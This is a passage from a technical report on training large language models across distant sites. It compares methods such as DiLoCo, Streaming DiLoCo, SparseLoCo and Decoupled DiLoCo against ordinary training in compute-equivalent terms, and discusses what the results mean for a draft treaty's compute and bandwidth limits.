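In this formula, every *additional* worker multiplies the loss above the floor C by the same factor. Up to eight workers, this is hard to distinguish from a power law. At 10,000, the predicted loss would be absurdly high. That prediction isn't credible either, but it shows how little the data constrain the loss at that scale.

Horoi and colleagues have since tested up to 128 workers, which they believe is far beyond the 16 to 20 of earlier studies. They kept H at 30 and total compute constant across worker counts. At 178 million parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 0.03% above that of ordinary training with two workers, 2.4% with eight and 16.5% with 128.

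Their results at two model sizes can be used to convert the difference in loss to compute without assuming anything about the floor. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.881 with the 178-million-parameter model and 2.633 with the 512-million-parameter one, which used 8.3 times as much compute. When training was split between 64 workers, the larger model reached 2.863, barely better than the smaller model with ordinary training, so splitting wasted almost seven eighths of the compute.

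The next table converts the results for the larger model by interpolating between these two ordinary runs. It includes IsoLoCo, an improved method that Horoi and colleagues propose, and compares each method with its own single-worker run.

| Workers | DiLoCo loss | DiLoCo fraction | IsoLoCo loss | IsoLoCo fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.630 | 1 | 2.589 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.639 | 0.92 | 2.593 | 0.96 |
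| 8 | 2.675 | 0.67 | 2.610 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 2.706 | 0.51 | 2.628 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 2.767 | 0.30 | 2.676 | 0.46 |
| 64 | 2.863 | 0.14 | 2.716 | 0.32 |

With DiLoCo, 64 workers needed about seven times as much compute as one worker. Epoch AI's rule predicts 2.25 times as much, and the joint fit predicts 2.7 times. The penalty at 64 workers was at least as large as the one Epoch AI's rule predicts for 10,000.

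Multiplying the number of workers by the fraction gives the size of the equivalent single run in pieces. With DiLoCo, this is about 5 pieces for 8 workers, 8 for 16, 10 for 32 and 9 for 64, so dividing the run among more than 32 workers gained nothing at this scale.

This is probably too pessimistic for a large run. Horoi and colleagues kept the total batch at about two million tokens, so each of the 64 workers had only about 33,000 tokens per step, which made its gradients noisy. Frontier models are trained with larger batches, so each worker could process more tokens per step. Horoi and colleagues also reused the outer optimiser's settings from the 178-million-parameter model, although earlier work found that the best values hardly change with model size.

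*Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (Filippova, Katharopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller penalty for a larger model. The model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 32 workers, each a single H100, with H = 100. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.41 after 26 billion tokens, whereas the methods with rare synchronisation needed 44 billion. With the model size fixed, 1.7 times as many tokens means 1.7 times as much compute, or a fraction of 0.59. That is about twice the 0.30 that DiLoCo achieved with 32 workers in the previous table, even though the sites synchronised less often.

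The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this to model size. Filippova and colleagues took the outer optimiser's settings from earlier work and used the same inner learning rate throughout, so tuning might have improved either side of the comparison. They also used ordinary training as the baseline, rather than a single DiLoCo worker.

Their own method reduces the arithmetic. Each worker runs the whole model forwards but updates only a fixed part of it, for example a quarter of the weights in certain layers. It freezes the rest until the next exchange, so it doesn't calculate gradients for those weights. The workers' parts overlap, so several workers train each weight. For the same final quality, this needed 15% fewer FLOP than DiLoCo, which would bring the penalty down from 1.7 to about 1.45. Freezing too much was counterproductive, because when each worker trained only an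 eighth of those layers, the model needed almost 50% more tokens to catch up.

The earlier *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an open-source version of the method, trained models with up to 1.1 billion parameters. According to Charles and colleagues, it and the original DiLoCo paper both found benchmark results comparable to or better than those of ordinary training. But benchmark noise could easily hide losses as small as those seen with few workers.

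### Combining the copies better

The penalty for using many workers depends partly on how the outer step combines their changes, and researchers are improving this quickly. IsoLoCo averages the workers' changes to a matrix, splits the result into independent directions using the same breakdown as Thérien and colleagues, and gives every direction the same strength, the mean of the original strengths. At 64 workers, this raised the fraction from 0.14 to 0.32. The equivalent single run grew from about 9 pieces to about 20, and it was still growing as Horoi and colleagues added workers.

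Most of IsoLoCo's improvement over DiLoCo comes from weakening the strongest directions in the averaged change. On the 178-million-parameter model with eight workers, the loss was 2.950 with DiLoCo and 2.889 with IsoLoCo. Reducing only the strengths above the mean gave 2.894, while raising only those below it gave 2.931. A few directions seem to dominate the averaged change more than they should.

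Changing the workers' optimiser has a similar effect. Muon evens out the strengths at every local step instead of once per round, and the workers' changes then agree more closely. With the smaller model, Horoi and colleagues got the lowest loss for 32 or more workers by using Muon for the local steps and IsoLoCo for the outer step. The gains from the two overlap, however, and at 128 workers adding Muon to IsoLoCo lowered the loss by a further 0.9%.

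Part of IsoLoCo's advantage is unrelated to splitting, since a single IsoLoCo worker already beats ordinary AdamW training by 1.7% at 512 million parameters. The fraction for 16 IsoLoCo workers is 0.70 when measured against a single IsoLoCo worker, but would be slightly above 1 against ordinary training. As with staging, a better recipe can hide the loss from splitting if the baseline doesn't use the same recipe.

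### How rarely the sites can synchronise

All the fractions so far, apart from those of Filippova and colleagues, are for H = 30. Sites with slower links need a longer interval between synchronisations, which reduces quality somewhat, but less than adding workers does.

Horoi and colleagues varied the synchronisation interval H for the 178-million-parameter model with eight workers, retuning each run. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.950 at H = 30 to 2.957 at 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240, and the compute fraction fell from about 0.5 to about 0.35. Keeping H at 30 and increasing the number of workers M eightfold, to 64, raised the loss to 3.195 and lowered the fraction to about 0.1. The convex theory doesn't explain why increasing M did more harm than increasing H by the same factor, since both affect its drift term equally.

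Charles and colleagues tried synchronisation intervals from 1 to 300 steps. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results, so the outer optimiser evidently works poorly on single steps. Beyond one step, the loss rose slowly with the interval, and more slowly in larger models. They concluded that workers can synchronise quite rarely when training large models. They retuned the outer learning rate for each interval but not the batch size or the workers' own learning rate.

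*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) found the opposite at longer intervals. Synchronising every 1,000 steps instead of every 100 made little difference to a model with 160 million parameters but noticeably worsened models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. The smallest model trained on a different dataset from the 600-million-parameter one, so size may not be the only reason. The conclusion of Charles and colleagues is therefore safe only up to about 300 steps.

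Sites with good links would not need such long intervals. The two half-clusters in the 70-billion-parameter example would spend 78% of their time computing with H = 100, and 91% with H = 300. Lengthening the interval further could save less than a tenth of the total time, so the developer would have little reason to accept a lower fraction. Developers can also compress each exchange, or let training continue while the data travels, and either allows more frequent synchronisation over the same link.

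## Large training runs carried out across distant sites

DiLoCo makes communication between sites rare, but each exchange still covers every parameter at once, and the sites wait until it finishes. For the 70-billion-parameter example, the connection carries 140 gigabytes in one burst, then sits idle until the next exchange. Later methods spread the exchange over time, reduce the amount of data sent, or let fast sites continue without waiting for slow ones. With few sites, these methods reduce quality only slightly, and one group has used them to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. That model's compute-equivalent fraction is unknown because there is no matching single run to compare it with.

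### Sending the model in fragments

In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) divide the model into fragments of three layers each. Every fragment still synchronises once in H steps, but at staggered times, so the sites send smaller amounts of data more often. The sites keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the fragment's average arrives a few steps later, each site either overwrites its own newer version of those layers with the average or blends the two. The sites also round each change to 4 bits before sending it, one for the sign and three for the exponent, and add up the received changes in full precision.

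These changes have little effect on the loss. With a 500-million-parameter model, continuing to train for up to 10 steps during an exchange raised the loss by less than 0.2%, and rounding to 4 bits had no visible effect. At one billion parameters and H = 30, the final loss was 2.48 with these changes, against 2.49 for both plain DiLoCo and ordinary training.

The table shows a longer test with H = 100, also at one billion parameters. The hours are estimates for a 1 Gbit/s connection between the sites.

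| Tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, Streaming DiLoCo | Hours, ordinary training | Hours, Streaming DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 billion | 2.67 | 2.66 | 109 | 0.9 |
| 100 billion | 2.52 | 2.51 | 438 | 3.5 |
| 250 billion | 2.45 | 2.45 | 1,097 | 8.8 |

With no communication delay, the longest run would take 6.75 hours. Over the whole run, the sites exchanged 400 times less data than in ordinary training.

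The fraction here is about 1, but the main experiments used only two sites, and plain DiLoCo also loses almost nothing with two. The experiments show that Streaming DiLoCo's three changes reduce the fraction very little, but not that it avoids the penalty for having many sites.

The saving in bandwidth matters more to a regulator. At 4 bits per parameter, the changes to the 70-billion-parameter model come to 35 gigabytes. With H = 100 and 1.6 seconds per step, the two half-clusters have 160 seconds to send them, so they need an average of 1.75 gigabits per second, far below the draft treaty's limit of 25.

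### Sending only the largest changes

Douillard and colleagues also tried to save bandwidth by replacing some of the changes with zeros. This made the model significantly worse, especially when they chose the zeros at random. SparseLoCo, the method in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), drops nearly all the changes but keeps a record of what it has left out. Each site stores the unsent remainder e and adds it to its next change Δ:

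1. a = βe + Δ
2. sent = the largest entries of a, rounded to a few bits
3. e ← a − sent

This is called error feedback. Suppose β is 0.95 and one parameter changes by 1 in every round, which is too little to rank among the largest entries. Its total grows to 1.95 in the second round and 2.85 in the third, and keeps growing until it is large enough to send. Small but consistent changes are therefore delayed rather than lost, while random ones tend to cancel out before they are large enough to send.

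*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of a 72-billion-parameter model in which each site sends only 64 entries from every block of 4,096. Each entry takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so positions make up most of the message. The 64 entries take 896 bits in total, about 146 times fewer than the 131,072 needed to send the whole block at 32 bits per entry.

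There is less evidence about SparseLoCo's quality than about Streaming DiLoCo's. With two billion parameters, 16 workers and H = 50, SparseLoCo beat DiLoCo while sending about 6% of the entries. But DiLoCo is a fairly weak baseline here, since its fraction with 16 workers was only about 0.5 in the 512-million-parameter experiments by Horoi and colleagues. Lidin and colleagues mention that SparseLoCo beat ordinary AdamW training on three benchmarks in small experiments with the same data, but they don't give the scores. SparseLoCo probably has a higher fraction than DiLoCo at this number of sites, but how much higher is unclear.

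### Letting sites fall out of step

In both methods, if one site is slow, the others wait for it, and if one fails, training stops everywhere. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google, 2026) lets training continue without the slow or failed sites. At each step, a central program called the syncer collects one of 24 fragments from whichever sites are ready, even if only one is. It waits briefly for others, then combines what it has and sends the result back. Sites that have processed more tokens since the last exchange get more weight. A site that has been down for a long time copies the current state from a healthy one before rejoining.

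The grace period was essential. The team trained a two-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips from two hardware generations, with the slowest group at least 18% behind the fastest. When the syncer waited for all eight groups, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. When it never waited for more than one, the chips were never idle, but the model's average score fell from 54.4 to 51.4 on text benchmarks and from 37.6 to 25.7 on image benchmarks. A grace period of up to one step raised the scores to 55.3 and 37.0 and still left no chips idle.

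The syncer also combines the sites' changes in a new way, averaging their lengths and directions separately. The changes point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel, and a plain average of M changes is about √M times shorter than a typical one. Averaging the lengths separately restores the lost length. With 16 sites, using this method for everything except the model's embedding layer raised the text score from 52.7 to 54.5 and the image score from 28.2 to 33.6.

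The next table compares ordinary training with Decoupled DiLoCo for a two-billion-parameter model trained on 26 billion tokens, without any hardware failures.

| Training | Text average | Image average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.1 | 38.2 |
| 2 sites | 55.1 | 36.8 |
| 4 sites | 55.9 | 36.8 |
| 8 sites | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 16 sites | 54.5 | 33.6 |

The image score is clearly lower with 16 sites, but the text scores are harder to interpret. Ordinary training on ten times as many tokens raised the text average by 6.7 points, so wasting a fifth of the compute should lower it by about 0.65 points. The gap with eight sites is 0.7 points. This agrees well with the losses that Charles and colleagues measured for eight workers, which imply that 70 to 80% of the compute is effectively used. But the gap could also be noise, because the scores for two and four sites differ by 0.8 points with no obvious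 cause.

The same doubt applies to larger models. With eight sites, the split run scored slightly higher than the single run on text at five billion parameters (62.8 against 62.5) and at nine billion (68.0 against 67.8). Both leads come from BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test. Without BoolQ, the split runs scored 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on text at all three sizes. They also scored 0.6 to 2.1 points lower on images at every size.

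Longer training favours the split run. After 1.3 trillion tokens, the two-billion-parameter model trained across eight sites scored 64.9 on text and 52.1 on images, compared with 64.5 and 50.6 for ordinary training. In the largest test, a five-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens, the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other. The team concludes that Decoupled DiLoCo matches ordinary training. That seems fair for benchmark scores, but a compute penalty of 10% or 20% would barely affect them. The baseline also lacks the outer optimiser, although a single cluster could use one too.

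To see whether a hidden weakness would appear later, the team fine-tuned the five-billion-parameter models in the same way.

| Test after fine-tuning | Ordinary | 8 sites | 8 sites, simulated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 21.4 | 18.6 | 18.3 |
| GMMLU (several languages) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 23.8 | 35.4 | 28.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 22.0 | 22.6 | 22.0 |

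The split models did much better in maths, but their scores are nearly seven points apart, so the size of that lead means little. Both did about three points worse on knowledge. Overall, there is no sign that fine-tuning makes a split model fall further behind.

### Gains in running time

Decoupled DiLoCo is mainly designed to keep chips busy when hardware fails. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure every 26 seconds. In the paper's simulation of such a cluster, ordinary training did useful work 27% of the time, or 58% if it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%, because a failure interrupts only the group in which it occurs.

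These gains don't change the compute-equivalent fraction, which ignores idle time. The split run finishes about 1.5 times faster but uses roughly the same FLOP. The failures did little harm to quality. The five-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text and 58.6 on images with 88% useful time, almost the same as without failures.

A developer can also add sites partway through. In one test, the team started with four groups and went up to 16 when spare chips were available, keeping the total compute the same. The run took 38% less time, and its loss rose by 0.23%, equivalent to roughly 5% of the compute. The chips used in a run can therefore change from day to day, which makes it harder for an inspector to identify them.

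The team also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model over a real network, at eight sites across the United States. Training ran at about the same speed as in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because the connections had no reserved bandwidth.

In the same work, rounding the exchanged changes to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.09%, but rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%. SparseLoCo also uses 2 bits but trains well, presumably because error feedback carries the rounding errors into later rounds.

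Gossip methods, such as NoLoCo and Factored Gossip DiLoCo, do without a central program. In each round, a site exchanges weights with only one or a few others, so no step depends on every site being reachable. However, updates spread slowly. If sites exchange weights in pairs, one site's update needs at least four rounds to reach all the sites in a group of 16, and the copies of the model never fully match during training. Gossip would also leave an inspector with no central point to monitor.

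### Covenant-72B

The largest model trained this way over the public internet is Covenant-72B, from the company Covenant AI and the Canadian research institute Mila. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (2024) was the main earlier run, with 10 billion parameters and one trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, INTELLECT-1 took 6 × 10^22 FLOP and Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23, eight times as much.

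Lidin and colleagues let anyone join their training run with a site that had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and up to 20 sites contributed to each round. In each round, sites trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model's weights, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, which used DiLoCo and sent its changes in 8-bit form, was computing only 82% of the time, even though it synchronised only every 100 steps and had a much smaller model.

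The organisers didn't know the contributors, so they needed a defence against useless or dishonest work. A validator program tested samples of the submitted changes to see whether they lowered the loss, and whether they lowered it more on the data assigned to the site than on other data. It then chose which changes to include, and contributors earned rewards through a blockchain. On average, 24.4 sites submitted changes in each round, and the validator accepted those from 16.9.

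The usual FLOP estimate leaves out the rejected work. If the rejected sites had computed as much as the accepted ones, the true total would be about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is probably too high, since some of them may have copied others or done very little. Still, a fair count of the split run's compute has to include whatever computing they did.

Lidin and colleagues compare the model with Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2, both trained on conventional clusters. LLM360 is an open-research project, and its K2 is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The FLOP figures in the table come from the formula 6ND, and the average covers all seven benchmarks.

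| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
| FLOP | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
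| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B is level with K2 on average and two points behind LLaMA-2-70B. It does relatively well on exam questions and less well on tests of common sense. After fine-tuning, it scored far higher than K2 at following instructions (64.7 against 45.5) but well below it on GSM8K's school maths (63.9 against 79.0).

The comparison is uncontrolled, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, so the fraction of 0.9 or more that these figures suggest is unreliable. Covenant-72B was trained mostly on DCLM, a carefully filtered web dataset released in 2024, a year after LLaMA-2. Its training ended with 14 billion tokens of better data, over a quarter of it instructions, and such a late stage can raise benchmark scores by itself. The models also use different tokenizers and training recipes.

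By one estimate, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. If Covenant-72B's data and recipe are two years ahead of LLaMA-2's, a single run with the newer recipe could match LLaMA-2-70B with a ninth of the compute, or about 9 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B used five times that much without quite matching LLaMA-2-70B, so the fraction would be no higher than 0.2. If there was no progress between the two recipes, the same benchmark scores would suggest a fraction above 1, so the scores alone aren't enough to determine the fraction.

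The results show that training across distant sites can work at this scale. About 17 sites trained the model at a time, out of at least 70 that took part at some point. The resulting model was broadly comparable with those trained on conventional clusters. The organisers had to hold the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps because fewer sites had joined than they expected, and they had to lower the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 when progress stalled late in training.

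Psyche Consilience, another model trained over the internet, has 40 billion parameters and used about 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing. The model used a different optimiser and different data, so splitting the run may not have caused the low score.

Covenant-72B's total training compute is 48 times the level at which the draft treaty would require approval for a run and about half the level at which it would ban one. A minimal site has eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s at Nvidia's rated speeds, which is just above the size at which states would have to register it. After compression, each site uploads about two gigabytes per round and downloads up to 37. Averaged over the round, the download rate is about a quarter of a gigabit per second, a hundredth of the treaty's bandwidth limit.

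In November 2026, the company Core Automation reportedly trained a mixture-of-experts model with about 32 billion parameters at two sites 9,000 miles apart and got results about 1% better than standard training with equal compute. Distance is a minor obstacle for methods like these, since a signal takes only about 70 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre. The small lead isn't surprising, since Charles and colleagues also found one. Theirs came from the outer optimiser rather than from splitting, and the same could be true here.

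### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across distant sites than pretraining. Generating the model's attempts at problems often takes most of the computing, and the machines that do it need only a copy of the model and send back text, so they don't have to exchange gradients. The copy can be a few updates old, because the model changes little between updates and the training software can correct for the difference. Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2 (2025), a 32-billion-parameter model whose attempts came from machines scattered across the internet. Scher and Thiergart suggest a bandwidth limit that would let text out of a data centre but not gradients, which would do little to stop this kind of training. The limit would have to block the new weights coming in, which for a 70-billion-parameter model are 140 gigabytes each time they are sent.

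### The distance to the frontier

Covenant-72B's training run was small by the standards of leading developers. Even Olmo 3 32B used over twice as much compute. The largest Llama 3 model, from 2024, used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 80 times as much as Covenant-72B.

Developers seldom publish the compute used to train their newest models, but the size of their clusters gives a rough idea of it. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes clusters of over 100,000 chips that are outgrowing single data centres. 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would match Covenant-72B's total compute in a little over three hours. In 100 days they would reach 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, about 700 times as much.

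Meta's Prometheus cluster is larger still. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes it as gigawatt-scale. One gigawatt could run around 700,000 H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts each including cooling and networking. Together they could train Covenant-72B in half an hour, and in 100 days they could do about 5,000 times as much computation. Newer chips do more computation per watt, but a developer wouldn't normally give a whole cluster to one run for that long. So as of late 2026, the largest training runs over the internet are probably hundreds to thousands of times smaller than the largest a leading developer can do.

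The evidence on quality comes from smaller runs. The largest controlled comparison in the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, with five billion parameters and one trillion tokens, used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is a sixteenth of Covenant-72B's total and about 1/300 of the EU's threshold.

Leading developers are also dividing their clusters between sites, but they don't have to rely on slow connections. According to Shilov, Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper estimates that ordinary training of a five-billion-parameter model across two data centres, with one second of computing per step, needs 104 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy 90% of the time. It estimates that Decoupled DiLoCo needs 1.7 gigabits per second, or 0.4 with 4-bit changes. A company that can afford a gigawatt of chips can also afford fast fibre,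 and if its sites exchange gradients at every step, it is doing ordinary training with a fraction of 1.

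## Limits on model size, batch size and data when the pieces are small

The DiLoCo experiments compare each split run with a single run that trains a model of the same size. That comparison is fair for a company with thousands of chips at every site, which can choose any model size. A developer with small sites may have to train a smaller model than would be best for its total compute, update it fewer times, or train it repeatedly on the same text. The fractions for rare synchronisation leave out most of these losses.

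### A model too small for its compute

Every DiLoCo worker holds the whole model. Training with AdamW takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 12 for the precise weights and the optimiser state, and 4 for the gradient and a working copy of the weights. A site with sixteen H100s has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold at most 70 to 80 billion parameters. Thérien and colleagues count four parameter-sized arrays for DiLoCo and three for MuLoCo, so changing the optimiser raises the limit by up to a third. A slow connection can impose a much lower limit. Epoch AI calculates that a home connection of 60 megabits per second can synchronise a model of only 600 million parameters in ten minutes, if the sites send uncompressed 32-bit numbers.

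For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. A model a quarter of that size, with 72 billion parameters, has to train on four times as many tokens to use the same compute. That is about 23 trillion tokens, or 320 per parameter.

The Chinchilla law shows what this costs. At the best size, the penalty for limited parameters makes up β/(α+β) of the loss above the floor, and the penalty for limited data makes up the remaining α/(α+β). Quartering the parameters multiplies the first penalty by 4^α, and quadrupling the tokens divides the second by 4^β. The loss above the floor therefore grows by the factor

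R = (β × 4^α + α × 4^(−β))/(α + β)

and the compute-equivalent fraction is R^(−1/γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β) as before. The table works this out for both published fits. It adds a third from Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, who fitted the same form to their own runs and got exponents of 0.313 and 0.282.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues | Bergsma and colleagues |
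|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter penalty, share of loss above floor | 46% | 51% | 47% |
| Change when the model is a quarter the size | × 1.60 | × 1.62 | × 1.54 |
| Data penalty, share of loss above floor | 54% | 49% | 53% |
| Change with four times the tokens | × 0.67 | × 0.60 | × 0.68 |
| Total change, R | × 1.10 | × 1.12 | × 1.09 |
| Fraction | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

About half the compute is wasted. This result doesn't depend on the loss floor or the total compute, so it is the same at every scale where the law holds. With the first two fits, the useful fraction of the compute is about 0.85 for a model half the best size and about 0.2 for a model a tenth the best size. These figures are rough because the Chinchilla form can be wrong by several percent of the loss when a model is very small for its data, and quartering the model raises the loss by only about 3% at a loss of 2.33.

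These limits matter less when developers would choose small models anyway, as they often do. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so small models take less compute to use. The example model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, is only 30% of the compute-optimal size for its training FLOP. If a single run matched the quarter-size model with about half the training compute, its model would be roughly three times as large and take roughly three times as much compute to run. At 10^25 FLOP, the small model's savings in use would offset its extra training compute after 15 to 18 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a popular product. Being unable to fit a larger model doesn't hurt a company that would have trained a 70-billion-parameter model anyway, but it does hurt a developer who wants the most capable model possible and has few users.

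### Splitting the layers between sites

A group of sites can train a model too large for any one of them by splitting it between them. In pipeline parallelism, each site stores a few consecutive layers, runs a batch of text through them, and sends the resulting activations to the site with the next layers. The sites then pass the gradients of those activations in the opposite direction. Several small groups of sequences move through the pipeline at once so that the sites don't have to wait for each other.

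According to *SENTINEL* (2026), a paper on checking the integrity of this kind of training, the SWARM method of 2023 combines it with ordinary data parallelism. Several sites hold copies of the same layers, and SWARM routes work among them, so losing one site doesn't stop the run. Pluralis, a company that develops and advocates such methods, reports in *Decentralized Training Looms* that SWARM trained a model of about 1.3 billion parameters over 200-megabit connections at roughly half the normal speed.

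If the sites send everything in full and update at every step, the calculation is the same as in ordinary training and the fraction is 1. The difficulty is bandwidth, because the sites can't save up their activations and send them once every hundred steps. Each activation is d numbers per token, where d is the model's width.

Suppose four sites with sixteen H100s each hold the 290-billion-parameter model, which has a width of 16,384. At 40% of rated speed, each site can process about 14,600 tokens per second through its quarter of the layers. At two bytes per number, each pair of neighbouring sites exchanges 3.8 gigabits per second in each direction. This traffic is continuous and exceeds the average for most DiLoCo runs, but it is well below the 25 gigabits per second in the draft treaty.

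Larger models spend a smaller share of their time on communication. Doubling the width doubles the size of the message for each token but quadruples the arithmetic in each layer, so communication time halves relative to computing time. Researchers call this the square-cube law. Putting more layers at each site also helps, since it adds arithmetic without adding messages.

Slower connections need compression, which is harder here than in DiLoCo. DiLoCo sites send changes to the weights, and the rounding errors from different workers partly average out. Here the sites send activations, so the next layer computes with any rounding error and passes it on. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan et al., 2025) proves that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In the paper's tests, the standard compression methods failed to train a model at hundredfold compression.

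The Protocol Models method changes the model so that sites have less data to send. It restricts the output of certain weight matrices in every layer to the same small subspace, with 40 dimensions instead of 4,096. After subtracting a fixed part that depends only on the input tokens, a site can send 40 numbers per token, and its neighbour can reconstruct all 4,096 exactly. The restriction gives the model less freedom to learn.

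Ramasinghe and colleagues report no penalty from this restriction. They trained a 640-million-parameter model on 12 billion tokens, and its perplexity on C4 (the exponential of the loss) was 12.53, against 12.61 for an ordinary model after the same number of steps. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 64 small chips across four regions, with connections as slow as 60 megabits per second. This training kept pace with a run in a single region, while uncompressed training over the same slow connections was 13 times slower.

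In an outside test, however, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026), in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, found that the method lost substantial quality when both models had the same number of tokens. When they let each boundary between sites learn its own subspace, the subspaces differed greatly, which suggests that one shared subspace is a poor fit. With a 150-million-parameter model in four pieces, their version stayed within about 0.08 of the uncompressed loss at sixteenfold compression.

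If the model trained on 10 billion tokens, as the dataset's name implies, the gap of 0.08 converts to a fraction of about 0.64. Janson and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so their negative assessment of it deserves some caution, but the two sets of results are hard to reconcile. It is not yet safe to assume a fraction of 1 for heavily compressed pipelines.

### Larger batches and fewer updates

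If a developer adds workers and each keeps the same batch size, the total batch grows with the number of workers and the run makes fewer updates from the same data. In the original *DiLoCo* (2023) paper, a conventional run that used the normal batch size for eight times as many updates ended with a better model than DiLoCo, but took eight times as long.

Larger batches are almost free at first. Each gradient becomes less noisy, so the model can make as much progress in half the steps. Eventually the extra tokens mostly confirm what the rest of the batch has already shown. Bergsma and colleagues describe this with a formula:

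D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

Training with batches of B tokens takes D = D_min(1 + B/B_crit) tokens to reach a given loss, where D_min is the number needed with small batches and B_crit is the critical batch size. At the critical size, training takes twice as much data and compute as with small batches, so the fraction D_min/D is 0.5. At a tenth of that size, the fraction is 0.91. In practice, the smallest possible batch isn't the best, although the formula implies that it is. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a scaling law that allows for both a critical batch size and an optimal one.

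Going far past the best batch size raises the loss substantially. For a 610-million-parameter model trained at 20 tokens per parameter, Bergsma and colleagues measured a loss of 2.563 at the best batch size, 2.625 at eight times that size and 2.891 at 32 times. These gaps convert to fractions of about 0.7 and 0.2.

The critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size. Bergsma and colleagues find that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. They cite an earlier study by Hanlin Zhang and colleagues (2024), which defines the critical batch size as the size at which training needs 20% more data and estimates it at 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. A long extrapolation of this formula gives 23 million tokens for a run on 5.8 trillion tokens and 44 million for a run on 23 trillion. A small model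 trained on too many tokens can therefore at least be trained with larger batches.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the limit more directly. They continued training from checkpoints of two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, for two billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. The largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of the other runs was close to zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens. A developer can therefore begin with small batches and enlarge them later. Doing this with the smaller model cut updates by 43% and gave a slightly lower loss.

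Small runs have less room to increase the batch size than large ones, but they still have some. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best loss after 10.4 billion training tokens varied by at most 0.004 across batch sizes from 256,000 to two million tokens.

DiLoCo seems to tolerate larger batches than ordinary training. From their fits for a 2.4-billion-parameter model, Charles and colleagues estimate that the best total batch is 1.7 times as large with one DiLoCo worker as with ordinary training, and 3.5 times as large with eight, though each of the eight still gets less than half the batch of an ordinary run.

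Thérien and colleagues found DiLoCo less tolerant of large batches at 3.1 billion parameters. Its loss worsened quickly as the batch grew, while MuLoCo stayed close to its best loss up to about eight million tokens. They estimated MuLoCo's critical batch size at two to four times DiLoCo's. Their 15-billion-parameter MuLoCo run with 16 workers used batches of 8.4 million tokens, against 2.1 million for ordinary AdamW, so it needed only a quarter as many updates. How far DiLoCo allows larger batches therefore depends a good deal on its inner optimiser.

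A single cluster with the same number of chips would also need large batches to finish equally fast. Much of this loss therefore comes from training quickly rather than from splitting the run, but the compute-equivalent fraction still has to include it when the baseline is a slower run with a better batch size.

### Running out of text

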